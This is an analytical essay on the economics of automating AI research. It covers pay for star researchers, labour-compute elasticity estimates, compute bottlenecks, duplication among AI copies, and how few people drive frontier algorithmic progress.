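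Some hiring seems to be aimed mainly at hurting a rival. A source at a large Chinese technology company told 36Kr, in a report carried by Wallstreetcn, that the company had listed a competitor's ten most important people and tried to recruit each of them. It encouraged those who refused to start their own businesses and offered to help them find investors. Helping a competitor's researcher leave for a startup does nothing for the company's own research, so the aim must have been to weaken the competitor. The commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, thinks this kind of defensive bidding drives the highest salaries, because buyers consider how much they would lose if a rival hired the person. He adds that the premium goes to whichever part of the work is currently the bottleneck, so a researcher's price will change when the bottleneck moves, even if their ability stays the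 same.

In *Startup Acquisitions*, Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023) analyse the same motive in companies that buy a startup to get its staff. In an illustration of their model with invented numbers, two rival companies each make a profit of 100, and a startup in an unrelated market makes 10. One of the companies has little use for the startup's staff, so buying the startup would raise its profit to only 105, less than the 110 that the two businesses make separately. But the rival might be able to use the staff well. If so, buying the startup would raise the rival's profit to 130 and cut the first company's to 70.

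If the first company pays 10 for the startup before the rival hears of it, it ends up with 95. If it waits, it keeps 100 when the rival has no use for the staff but falls to 70 when the rival does. Buying is better if the chance that the rival can use the staff exceeds one in six. Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. It wastes talent, because the staff would have been more productive at the startup or at the rival. A company can license out technology it can't use well, but it can't do that with people.

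Famous AI researchers don't fit this model very well. Benkert and colleagues find that hoarding is less common when companies bid at the same time or when the people being hired can bargain hard, and every lab already knows who the stars are. But open bidding can still push pay above what a person adds. Suppose both companies could use the staff well, and each would make 100 if neither hired them. If one hires them, it makes 130 before paying them and its rival makes 70, so each would bid up to 60, although the staff add only 30 to the winner's profit. The other 30 is what the winner pays to keep them from the rival. After paying 60, the winner is left with 70, the same as the loser, so both are worse off than if neither had bid.

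宁明亮Seerning reports that the data firm People in AI counted 778 research scientists joining Meta in the year to August 2026 and 785 leaving. These figures are rough because they come from LinkedIn profiles, but they fit a market in which labs bid fiercely for staff and gain few on balance.

Ho suggests that labs also pay stars to manage teams, which adds value beyond their own research. But Zuckerberg said recruits to Meta's new lab ask for "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs," the chips used to train AI (quoted by Siegler in *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*). If he is right, management explains little of the pay there, though he was trying to attract recruits when he said this.

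Fame is also worth paying for. Amy Anton, a recruiter of AI talent, told The Washington Post that signing a big name attracts other researchers, as a star quarterback attracts other players. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler 2005) defends a similar explanation of stardom, which rivals Rosen's. Rosen thought stars are at least somewhat more talented than everyone else, but Adler argues they needn't be, because audiences prefer performers whom other people already know. Likewise, a lab might pay a fortune for a researcher who is no better than a less famous one if other researchers would follow.

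Finally, the labs may be paying too much. Gabaix and Landier show that when a small fraction of companies overpay their chief executives, every chief executive's pay can rise by a lot, because other companies have to match the offers. Siegler thinks Meta's offers had this effect on AI researchers' pay, and Ho acknowledges that labs may misjudge how much quality matters.

### How much of a star's ability is the team's

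Even a star's record may be a poor guide to the star's ability. The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* describes research by Boris Groysberg and colleagues on top-ranked investment analysts who changed employers. They often still covered the same companies for the same clients, but did worse than stars who stayed. Performance suffered much less among those who moved with their teammates. In American football, wide receivers, who depend on complicated plans, also did worse after changing teams, but punters, who mostly kick the ball, did not.

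Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, go further and reject the idea that one engineer can be worth ten others. They cite a study of publications from 1900 to 2011 in which papers by larger teams consistently had more impact. This is weaker evidence than the analysts' moves, because larger teams may attract better people or take on more important problems, and a team can produce great work even if one member supplies most of the ideas.

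The Economist argues that hiring stars may make more sense in AI, where a few people with up-to-date knowledge can have a disproportionate effect. Copying could also avoid the analysts' problem of having to work without their usual colleagues, because a lab with AI systems able to do the work of a whole team could copy the whole team.

### Copying a star or copying a colleague

If the superstar effect explains most of the pay gap, it may hardly matter whom a lab copies. In the compute budget example, the colleague's 10% saving lets the lab do 1.111 times as much work on the same budget, and the star's 11% saving lets it do 1.124 times as much. Copying the star instead of the colleague gets the lab about 1% more work, although the star earns 101 times as much. The lab would still copy the star, since both copies need the same chips, but that choice shouldn't speed up research much.

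Rosen's theory doesn't prove that the gap in ability is this small. Ho says he knows of no good way to measure researcher quality. RE-Bench, a set of research tasks from the evaluation group METR, is one attempt, but its tasks are small and isolated, while real projects involve millions of lines of code and a lot of coordination.

Ho also mentions that good research may need several skills whose effects multiply, so someone 30% better than a colleague at each of five skills would be 3.7 times as productive. He offers this as another reason to expect large gaps in pay, but it also implies a larger gap in ability, which strengthens the case for copying the best researchers.

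Small differences in research taste could also matter a great deal when experiments are scarce. Suppose each insight makes training 10% more efficient. After five rounds of ten experiments, a lab with the star's taste has 15 insights and is 4.2 times as efficient as when it began, while a lab with the colleague's taste has ten insights and is 2.6 times as efficient. The first lab is now about 60% more efficient than the second, with the same number of chips. Copies of a single AI system would probably have very similar taste, so a lab that had copied the colleague couldn't easily make up the difference with more copies.

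As Ho himself suspects, none of this does much to weaken the case for an intelligence explosion. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that every worker at their automated company is as good as the world's 100 best. But if the best are only slightly better than the median, nearly all of the speedup they predict has to come from the workers' numbers and speed.

The superstar explanation works only if quantity can't replace quality, which Ho believes because labs can't run enough experiments. Anyone who accepts that reason should also doubt that thousands of ordinary copies would achieve much, which is a problem for people who predict a large speedup. They can avoid it by attributing the pay gap to trade secrets or defensive bidding, since neither implies that additional researchers would be of little use.

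## The case that more researchers, human or copied, would add little

Copying a researcher gives a lab more ideas to test but no more chips to test them with. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* treats the shortage of chips for experiments as the most important fact about automating AI research. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the Gemini program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute."

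The magazine guesses, very roughly, that a lab uses 60% of its compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and only 10% for experiments. It argues that copies would take chips from experiments, so the lab should run none unless their ideas are better than those of the best people. That goes too far, because copies could do more than think up ideas. For example, a copy that spots a mistake before a large experiment starts might save more computation than it uses.

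### How labour and compute combine

How much the extra labour helps depends on how well it can make up for missing compute. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a lab's algorithms, and Ȧ is how fast it improves. K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and F combines the two into a quantity of research effort. θ is a constant that sets the scale.

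The exponent φ describes whether ideas get harder to find. If φ is 1, a constant research effort improves the algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0.5, then once the algorithms are four times as good, the same effort improves them by only half that percentage. The exponent λ measures the parallelisation penalty that Greenblatt allowed for. If λ is 1, there is no penalty, and if it is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, as economists do.

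For F, Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can add. The formula divides by zero when σ is exactly 1, so economists use its limit there, the Cobb-Douglas form K^γ × L^(1−γ).

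Suppose a lab replaces each employee with 30 copies that work 30 times as fast, so that it has 900 times as much labour. Its experiment compute stays the same. If labour and compute have equal weight, research effort rises as follows:

| Elasticity σ | Rise in research effort with 900 times the labour | Rise with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 300-fold | no limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 30-fold | no limit |
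| 0.83 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.7 | 4.5-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | none | none |

These figures leave out the parallelisation penalty. With λ at 0.5, the 300-fold rise in effort would speed up progress 17-fold, and the 30-fold rise would speed it up five- or sixfold. The weights also affect the result. The Gemini researcher's guess fits a Cobb-Douglas formula with a weight of 0.7 on compute and no parallelisation penalty. Under that formula, 900 times the labour would speed up progress about eightfold.

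The elasticity also affects whether the loop of copies making room for more copies can accelerate. Forethought's r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total research effort, equals λ ÷ (1−φ) in this notation. If labour and compute are substitutes, the loop accelerates when r is above 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, r multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put that weight at about a third, based on how labs divide their research spending. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, so the product is between about 0.4 and 0.6, and the loop would fade. If the inputs are complements, the loop accelerates only if φ is above 1. A lab with a fixed number of human researchers would then accelerate too, without any copies, and Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

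### What four labs bought as prices changed

For lack of an estimate of σ for AI research, sceptics had borrowed one from American manufacturing, where economists put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from the choices of four labs, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' time in those years. A lab that wants the most research for its money should respond by using more compute per researcher, and the size of its response reveals σ:

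ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + a constant

In this equation, w is the wage and r is the rental price of a unit of compute (not Forethought's r). When wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab uses four times as much compute per researcher if σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5.

They had 27 data points, each for one lab in one year. Headcounts came from the data firm PitchBook and included staff who do no research. Wages came from financial statements where those existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Chip prices came from cloud rental prices, adjusted for performance. They had almost no data on experiment compute, so they took estimates of each lab's training compute and assumed that experiments always used a third as much, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

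Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. But a lab that trains larger models may also need larger experiments, as Moonshot did when Muon failed at 53 billion parameters. In a second version, they therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, meaning experiments about as large as its main training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

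A hypothetical example shows how the same purchases can support both results. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a lab responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. The lab now spends ten times as much on compute per researcher. Because its budget has shifted toward the input that became cheaper, the inputs look like substitutes, with a σ of 2.

Now suppose that the lab's largest training runs also grew 1,000-fold. A near-frontier experiment then costs 100 times as much as before, and the lab can run only a tenth as many per researcher. Its spending on compute per researcher still rises tenfold, but it has shifted its budget toward an input that became more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without something. This calculation gives a σ of 0.5.

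Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the answer. But the second version also has a serious weakness. It assumes that experiments always use a third as much compute as training, which means that every lab in the data can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Its estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how headcounts changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

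Whitfill and Wu's two estimates stayed on opposite sides of 1 when they restricted the data to recent years or to DeepMind. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, so the result favouring substitution depends on how those prices are calculated.

One reader of an early version noticed that the data implied OpenAI had spent about $30 million on research compute in 2023 and 2024, when it had spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that understating compute by a constant factor wouldn't change the estimate, but he agreed that the discrepancy should make people less confident in it. Another reader doubted that labs buy the best mix of inputs, because they spend more on chips than on researchers. This reader guessed that doubling the researchers would multiply output by 1.5, while doubling the chips would multiply it by only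 1.18. Whitfill accepted that rapid hiring might cost more than wages alone, which could bias the result.

A third objection was that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many copies and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs grow together, so the loop can accelerate whenever r is above 1, even if they are complements. Whitfill said this changed his mind about how much σ matters. The objection doesn't hold if experiments have to grow with the largest models, because better algorithms don't change how many experiments of that size fit into a lab's budget. A lab could avoid this limit by no longer making its models larger, much as Greenblatt suggested for AutomatedCorp.

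Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The best test they propose would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also call the evidence mixed. They think the available data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody outside the labs knows whether they must.

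### Ideas that pay off only at scale

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides past algorithmic innovations into two kinds. Compute-independent innovations help small models and continue to help larger ones. Compute-dependent innovations help only with a lot of compute, and do little for small models or even harm them.

Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range, is compute-independent. It sped up the small networks of 2016, and developers still use it. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, is compute-dependent. Its inventors tested it in 2019, mainly on models too small to run short of memory, so its benefits weren't obvious until models grew.

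Josephson's team tested several innovations on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent ones together had the same effect as 3.5 times as much compute. He credits the transformer, which he classes as compute-dependent, with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, and guesses that compute-dependent innovations account for about 99% of the total gain so far. If so, copies that could run only small experiments would miss the innovations that produce most of the gain. But the team tested only one small model size and relied on published research for the rest, so its own experiments couldn't show how the gains change with scale.

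Epoch AI discusses a study that varied the amount of computation used in training. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design for processing text, when training took 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Projected to 10^23 operations, the total efficiency gain exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the largest figures are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

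These results suggest that a lab may need much more compute to benefit from an innovation than to discover it. A single H100 can perform 10^15 operations in seconds, and the transformer was already well ahead at that size. A careful researcher could also have seen its lead growing between the two small tests. But getting the 20,000-fold gain takes an enormous training run. If much of what looks like algorithmic progress came from scaling up a few old ideas, the usual estimates overstate researchers' contribution, and copies with a fixed supply of chips couldn't repeat that progress. Epoch AI thinks this limit may apply less to gains from better training data.

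### What five lab researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered the 900-fold scenario. Each person at the company would have 30 copies with the same skills, working 30 times as fast. The copies would run on additional chips rather than take any from experiments, and compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

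| Researcher | Speedup of a large project they had worked on | Overall progress | Time saved by running smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' worth in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 5% speedup |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 1.5 | More than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' worth in 3 | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | "Massively" faster |
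| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 15% to 20% speedup |

Forethought summarises the answers as a speedup of between 2 and 20 times, which is large but far smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour. If every doubling of labour helped equally, each would raise the pace of progress by between 7% and 36%.

Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Another thought that many people are already good at choosing experiments, and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Labs usually catch bugs in small trials before starting a large run, so removing bugs would help less than it might seem. One researcher also described companies where engineers spend so much time reviewing each other's code that hiring more of them slows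 everything down.

The optimists expected the copies to get more out of the same chips. One suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, and that the copies would run more of those. Another expected a new paradigm comparable to the transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would bring it much sooner. Some work also needs little compute. One researcher said that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, is short of talent rather than chips.

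Much of the disagreement seems to be about how useful small experiments are. Researchers 3 and 4 expected the most from them and thought a large project would go about ten times as fast. Researcher 1 expected almost nothing from them and thought the project would go only 1.5 times as fast. Researcher 5 doesn't fit this pattern, and five people are too few to establish one.

The interviews are weak evidence about σ. With equal weights and no parallelisation penalty, 2-fold and 20-fold speedups correspond to elasticities of about 0.5 and 0.93, which would make labour and compute complements. But a Cobb-Douglas formula with a moderate parallelisation penalty could also produce an 11-fold speedup. The answers are evidence against an elasticity of zero, because even researcher 1 expected some speedup without extra experiments. Forethought found the five researchers through its professional networks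 and thinks they best represent people who expect rapid progress, so other researchers might have given lower figures.

### When copies have the same ideas

Even with unlimited chips, copies might waste much of their effort by thinking of the same things. A factory with twice the workers and machines can make twice as many cars. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling the inputs to research isn't guaranteed to double its useful output, because a second copy of a paper is worth almost nothing.

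Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple if they search for long enough. Robots, which stand for AI agents, pick faster but can reach only the lower branches. With slightly simplified notation, the share of apples still on the tree is

h × e^(−P−R) + (1−h) × e^(−P)

Here h is the share of apples within the robots' reach, and P and R measure how much searching people and robots have done. Suppose the robots can reach 60% of the apples and work alone. One unit of searching leaves 62% of the apples on the tree, and two units leave 48%. The robots can never get the figure below 40%. People working alone would leave 37% after one unit and 14% after two, and would eventually pick nearly everything.

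Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth between a week and a month of a professional's work. Running the same agent again would find less, because the first run would already have found most of the improvements within its ability. Progress would jump with each new generation of models but soon level off, and people would then be needed until the next generation arrived. The NanoGPT speedrun fits this picture so far. People contributed Muon and a new form of attention, while two of the improvements made with AI, replacing slow code with faster library calls and merging two operations on the chip, saved only about 1% each.

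This objection applies more to today's agents than to the copies in the argument. An AI copy can by definition do a researcher's work, so it could reach the whole tree. When h is 1, the formula becomes e^(−P−R), and the copies' efforts add to people's. Cunningham and Shetty point out that the model also leaves out the shortage of experiment compute.

A copy of a human researcher might still have limits of its own, however. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper that defends the possibility of very rapid AI progress, one of the authors imagined duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a top lab. The author thought n copies of Ava would contribute more than n newly hired engineers, because talent is limited and a lab that keeps hiring has to accept less and less talented people, while every copy is as good as Ava. The copies would start with the same ideas and training,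 but they could retrain and come up with new ideas, as engineers do.

A critic agreed that a few copies of Ava would increase output roughly in proportion, but expected each copy beyond that to add less and less. A company staffed entirely by Avas, the critic argued, would be a "literal groupthink factory," because everyone would share her blind spots and nobody would notice them. The critic thought science usually advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement rather than through one genius.

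Suppose each researcher has a 20% chance of thinking of some important idea. Ten researchers who think independently have an 89% chance that at least one of them does. Ten copies of Ava who think alike have only a 20% chance. Real copies would fall in between, because a lab could give them different papers to read and different problems to solve. Hiring researchers less able than Ava can therefore add something that copying her can't, though her copies would probably be better at work such as writing code and checking results. A lab could also copy several people who think differently.

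Trammell raises the same worry about current models. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who argued about it for years. But he expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. AI teams should also be easier to coordinate, for the reasons Aschenbrenner gave.

He thinks the number of researchers who could usefully work at once would still be limited. Some steps have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips allow more experiments at once without making any single experiment finish sooner. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, the researcher Aschenbrenner wanted to copy, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. The usual formula implies that they could, because if λ is constant, enough additional researchers can produce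 any speed of progress. Trammell expects a large jump when AI takes over research, after which progress may depend on how quickly labs learn to divide up the work. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the speedrun, to see when they begin to duplicate each other's work.

### Getting more from each experiment

The main reply to the argument about scarce chips is Aschenbrenner's claim that better researchers would need fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for this. Its full formula for the number of near-frontier experiments is x × (experiment compute ÷ training compute), where x measures how much a lab gains by learning from small tests. If researchers can predict how an idea will work in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. A constant x doesn't change their results. But if AI researchers could raise x from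 10 to 100, the lab would in effect have ten times as many experiments on the same chips, and progress could speed up a lot even if labour and compute were perfect complements.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives several other reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck. Economists usually estimate σ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, so applying their estimates to a rise of several orders of magnitude is a huge extrapolation. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful, and fast-thinking AI researchers might do this in days or weeks. A lab also needs only one productive route that uses little compute, such as better data, better tools around a finished model, or small experiments.

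Davidson also applies the economists' estimates to AI research, where they would cap the speedup at between 2 and 100 times, even with an unlimited number of superhuman researchers. He finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, but these are judgements, and he admits that a sceptic could simply accept a low cap. Researcher 1 thought 30 years of progress would take ten, a speedup of only three times, but was considering copies no smarter than the people they replaced.

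Davidson's strongest evidence is that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell sharply. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. Josephson replies that "small" experiments have grown too. A trial on hundreds of H100s is small for a leading lab but would have been enormous a few years earlier, and it may be large enough to reveal an idea that depends on large amounts of compute. This fits Davidson's evidence, but it also means that past progress relied on a growing supply of chips, and the copies would have to work without one if that growth stopped.

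The two sides differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could produce a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, puts the chance of similar progress at about 15%.

Davidson also points out that economists' estimates of σ measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee. This supports copying the best person rather than the median one, and it suggests a larger gap in ability than the superstar theory requires. But once every worker is a copy of that person, making more copies won't repeat the sixfold gain. Any further gain in quality would have to come from AI researchers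 better than anyone the lab could copy.

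## How few people do the work

AI copies would help a lab most if very few people can do the work that limits its progress. Writers often put the number at "a few hundred people", but they use that figure for groups of very different sizes. They may mean the people who can lead a large training run, the people who invent new methods, all researchers at the frontier labs, or all employees of those labs.

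The estimated effect of copying depends on which group of people is counted. Suppose a lab runs 100,000 AI copies. If progress depends on 200 people, the copies expand that workforce about 500-fold, but if it depends on 4,000, they expand it only about 25-fold. With Greenblatt's lowest exponent for the parallelisation penalty, 0.4, the 500-fold expansion would speed up the work 12-fold and the 25-fold expansion less than fourfold.

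### Where "a few hundred" comes from

Shulman's 2023 count of a few hundred people at OpenAI covered its whole staff and was about right. The Information reported that the company had 375 employees in February of that year and 770 months later. Even his total for AI research, thousands or tens of thousands of people, is small compared with the chip industry. He told Patel that Nvidia had low tens of thousands of people designing AI chips and that TSMC had more than 70,000 employees.

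Aschenbrenner (2024) also wrote of "a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, who he thought understood what AI was about to do to the world. That group could include people who had never improved an algorithm. His essay gives two counts of researchers, a few hundred at the leading lab and Bradbury's figure of perhaps a thousand across all the labs. These are more relevant to the claim, but they are insiders' guesses and more than two years old.

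Forbes Croatia's *Velike tehnološke tvrtke žele privući najbolje stručnjake*, which relays a 2026 Euronews article, goes further and puts the number of people who can build frontier systems at scale at perhaps a few hundred, without giving a source. It applies that description loosely, because it values two of the five famous people in AI it profiles for skills that are useful to a lab but don't involve inventing algorithms. It values Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, largely for her ability to attract other researchers, and Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI lab, for knowing how to organise data, infrastructure and people.

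The most specific number comes from a recruiter called York, who told 36Kr, in the report that Wallstreetcn carried, that 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Someone in ByteDance's personnel department said that when the company began hunting for core researchers in 2024, its list had only a few hundred names. Another recruiter thought each large company had 10 to 20 researchers whose departure the whole industry would notice, so ten such companies would have 100 to 200.

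These figures agree fairly well, but they all come from recruiters, who probably work from similar lists and have a reason to make their candidates sound rare. Some recruiters trying to lure OpenAI researchers to China tell them that they are only one of several hundred top researchers at OpenAI. If that is even roughly true of one company, the world total must be well above a few hundred.

36Kr attributes the shortage to the fact that only a few companies and top labs own enough chips for a run on 10,000 of them, and each run needs very few people in charge. So the 200 may be scarce mainly because few others have had the chance to learn. In 2024 even experience with a thousand chips was rare, and investors pursued Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, who had used more than 4,000. More people will get this experience as more companies buy large clusters, but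 a lab with a capable enough AI system wouldn't have to wait for that.

### How many people the labs employ

At the level of whole companies, "a few hundred" is badly out of date:

| | Early 2023 | Later in 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | 4,500 (March) |
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | 5,300 (September) |

The 2023 figures come from The Information. Anthropic's recent figure comes from its filing to sell shares, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The company had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Google DeepMind had many more employees than either company when Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) compared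 them.

The comparison with Google is rough. Epoch AI's *AI companies* counts only the staff of DeepMind, Google's main AI division. This leaves out people who work on AI elsewhere in Google, as well as many support staff whose counterparts are included in OpenAI's total. The totals also exclude contractors, and companies differ in how much work they give them.

Most of the jobs the labs are advertising are not in research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorted the labs' openings in early March by type of work. Research made up 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's, while sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's and 28% of OpenAI's. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research.

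Job openings show where a company wants to grow, not whom it already employs, so applying Anthropic's 12% to its 5,300 employees, which gives about 640 researchers, is not a reliable estimate. A lab that hired its researchers first and now has a product to sell would advertise mostly for salespeople. Denain and Hutcheson add that one posting may lead to one hire, ten or none. The best-known researchers probably don't get their jobs by answering advertisements.

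LinkedIn profiles give a more direct estimate, though also a shaky one. 宁明亮Seerning reports that the data firm People in AI put Meta's yearly loss of research scientists at about 19%, the highest rate among the four labs it compared. The firm counted 785 departures, so Meta must have had about 4,100 people in such roles. Some of them surely work on things other than frontier models, because the firm identifies researchers by keywords and by what people write about themselves. Still, the research staff of one large company seems to be in the thousands.

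Anthropic's growth, as reported by People in AI, is harder to reconcile with a small, fixed pool of talent. The lab's research staff grew by about 150% in a year, and nearly three quarters of them had been there for less than twelve months. Average experience in the team was 12 to 16 years, so the lab did not grow by hiring beginners. Some of the newcomers came from rivals, which adds nothing to the world's supply, and nobody outside the lab knows how many of them do the work that matters most.

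### Whom the author lists credit

Counting the inventors themselves is harder, but author lists are a place to start. A single method can come from a small group. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and Muon has seven credited inventors. The paper on making Muon work in larger models has 28 authors.

The lists for whole models are much longer. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, names about 200 people, 18 of them core contributors, in its 2025 report on R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors. Google was probably more generous with credit, and its model also took more kinds of input and had to fit into many more products. Comparable research alone would hardly have required 15 times as many people.

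A long list is therefore weak evidence of how many people had the important ideas. DeepSeek's report on V3, the model from which it made R1, even has separate headings for people who labelled data and people who worked on business and compliance. The "core" label narrows the list, but the company decides who gets it and doesn't explain who contributed what. Adding up the lists of several labs would also count some people twice. For example, Cheng Ye'an was a core contributor to GLM-4.5 at the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. He joined Moonshot this year, according to Wallstreetcn, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K3 lists him as an author.

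The lists miss people too. Moonshot trained its models with the Muon optimizer, but its author lists don't include Muon's inventors. When a lab keeps a method secret, it publishes no paper that would name the inventors. If the best current methods are the ones labs hide most carefully, public lists leave out the people a count of inventors should include.

No reliable count of inventors exists. A single method often has fewer than 30 inventors, but the total number of people who have invented something the labs use is certainly larger than the few dozen whose names people in the field would recognise. Bradbury's estimate of a thousand may be the right order of magnitude, but it could easily be three times too high or too low.

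### Methods from outside the best-known labs

The transformer is the best evidence that very few people drive algorithmic progress. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances that Josephson's team found were the transformer or methods derived from it. If he is right that such advances account for most of the gain so far, much of that gain goes back to one paper by eight people then at Google. They built on earlier work by researchers at the University of Montreal, who had introduced attention, the transformer's central mechanism, for machine translation three years earlier.

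The methods that help at every scale have more scattered origins. Josephson's team tested three of them together, and none was mainly the work of a frontier lab:

- Layer normalisation came mostly from the University of Toronto.
- FlashAttention, which speeds up attention by moving less data in and out of a chip's slower memory, came from a group led from Stanford.
- Rotary position embedding, a way of telling the model where each word stands in the text, came from Zhuiyi, a small company in Shenzhen. Jianlin Su, its main inventor, later worked at Moonshot and helped to adapt Muon for large models.

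The labs hire people who have already invented something elsewhere, such as Su and Keller Jordan, the inventor of Muon, who is now at OpenAI. A list of today's employees can therefore make invention look more concentrated than it was when the work was done. But if the labs hire most of the successful outsiders, future invention could become as concentrated as the lists suggest.

Many improvements never become famous. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that every frontier AI company regularly finds ways to get more from its compute, frequently about 1.2 times as much, sometimes about 2 times, and once in a while about 10 times. Someone who finds a tenfold gain contributes as much as about 13 of the small improvements compounded. But the small ones are frequent, and it would be surprising if the same few people found them all.

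DeepSeek is the usual example of what a small team can do with limited chips. The final training run for V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million, about 11 times as much, on better chips. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules.

Josephson attributes the saving to better algorithms. One, a mixture-of-experts design, activates only a small part of the model for each token. Another compresses the data the model stores about earlier words, and a third does much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. The 2.788 million hours exclude the experiments DeepSeek needed to get these methods working. DeepSeek also didn't invent all of them. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google showed in 2017 how to use mixtures of experts in large language models.

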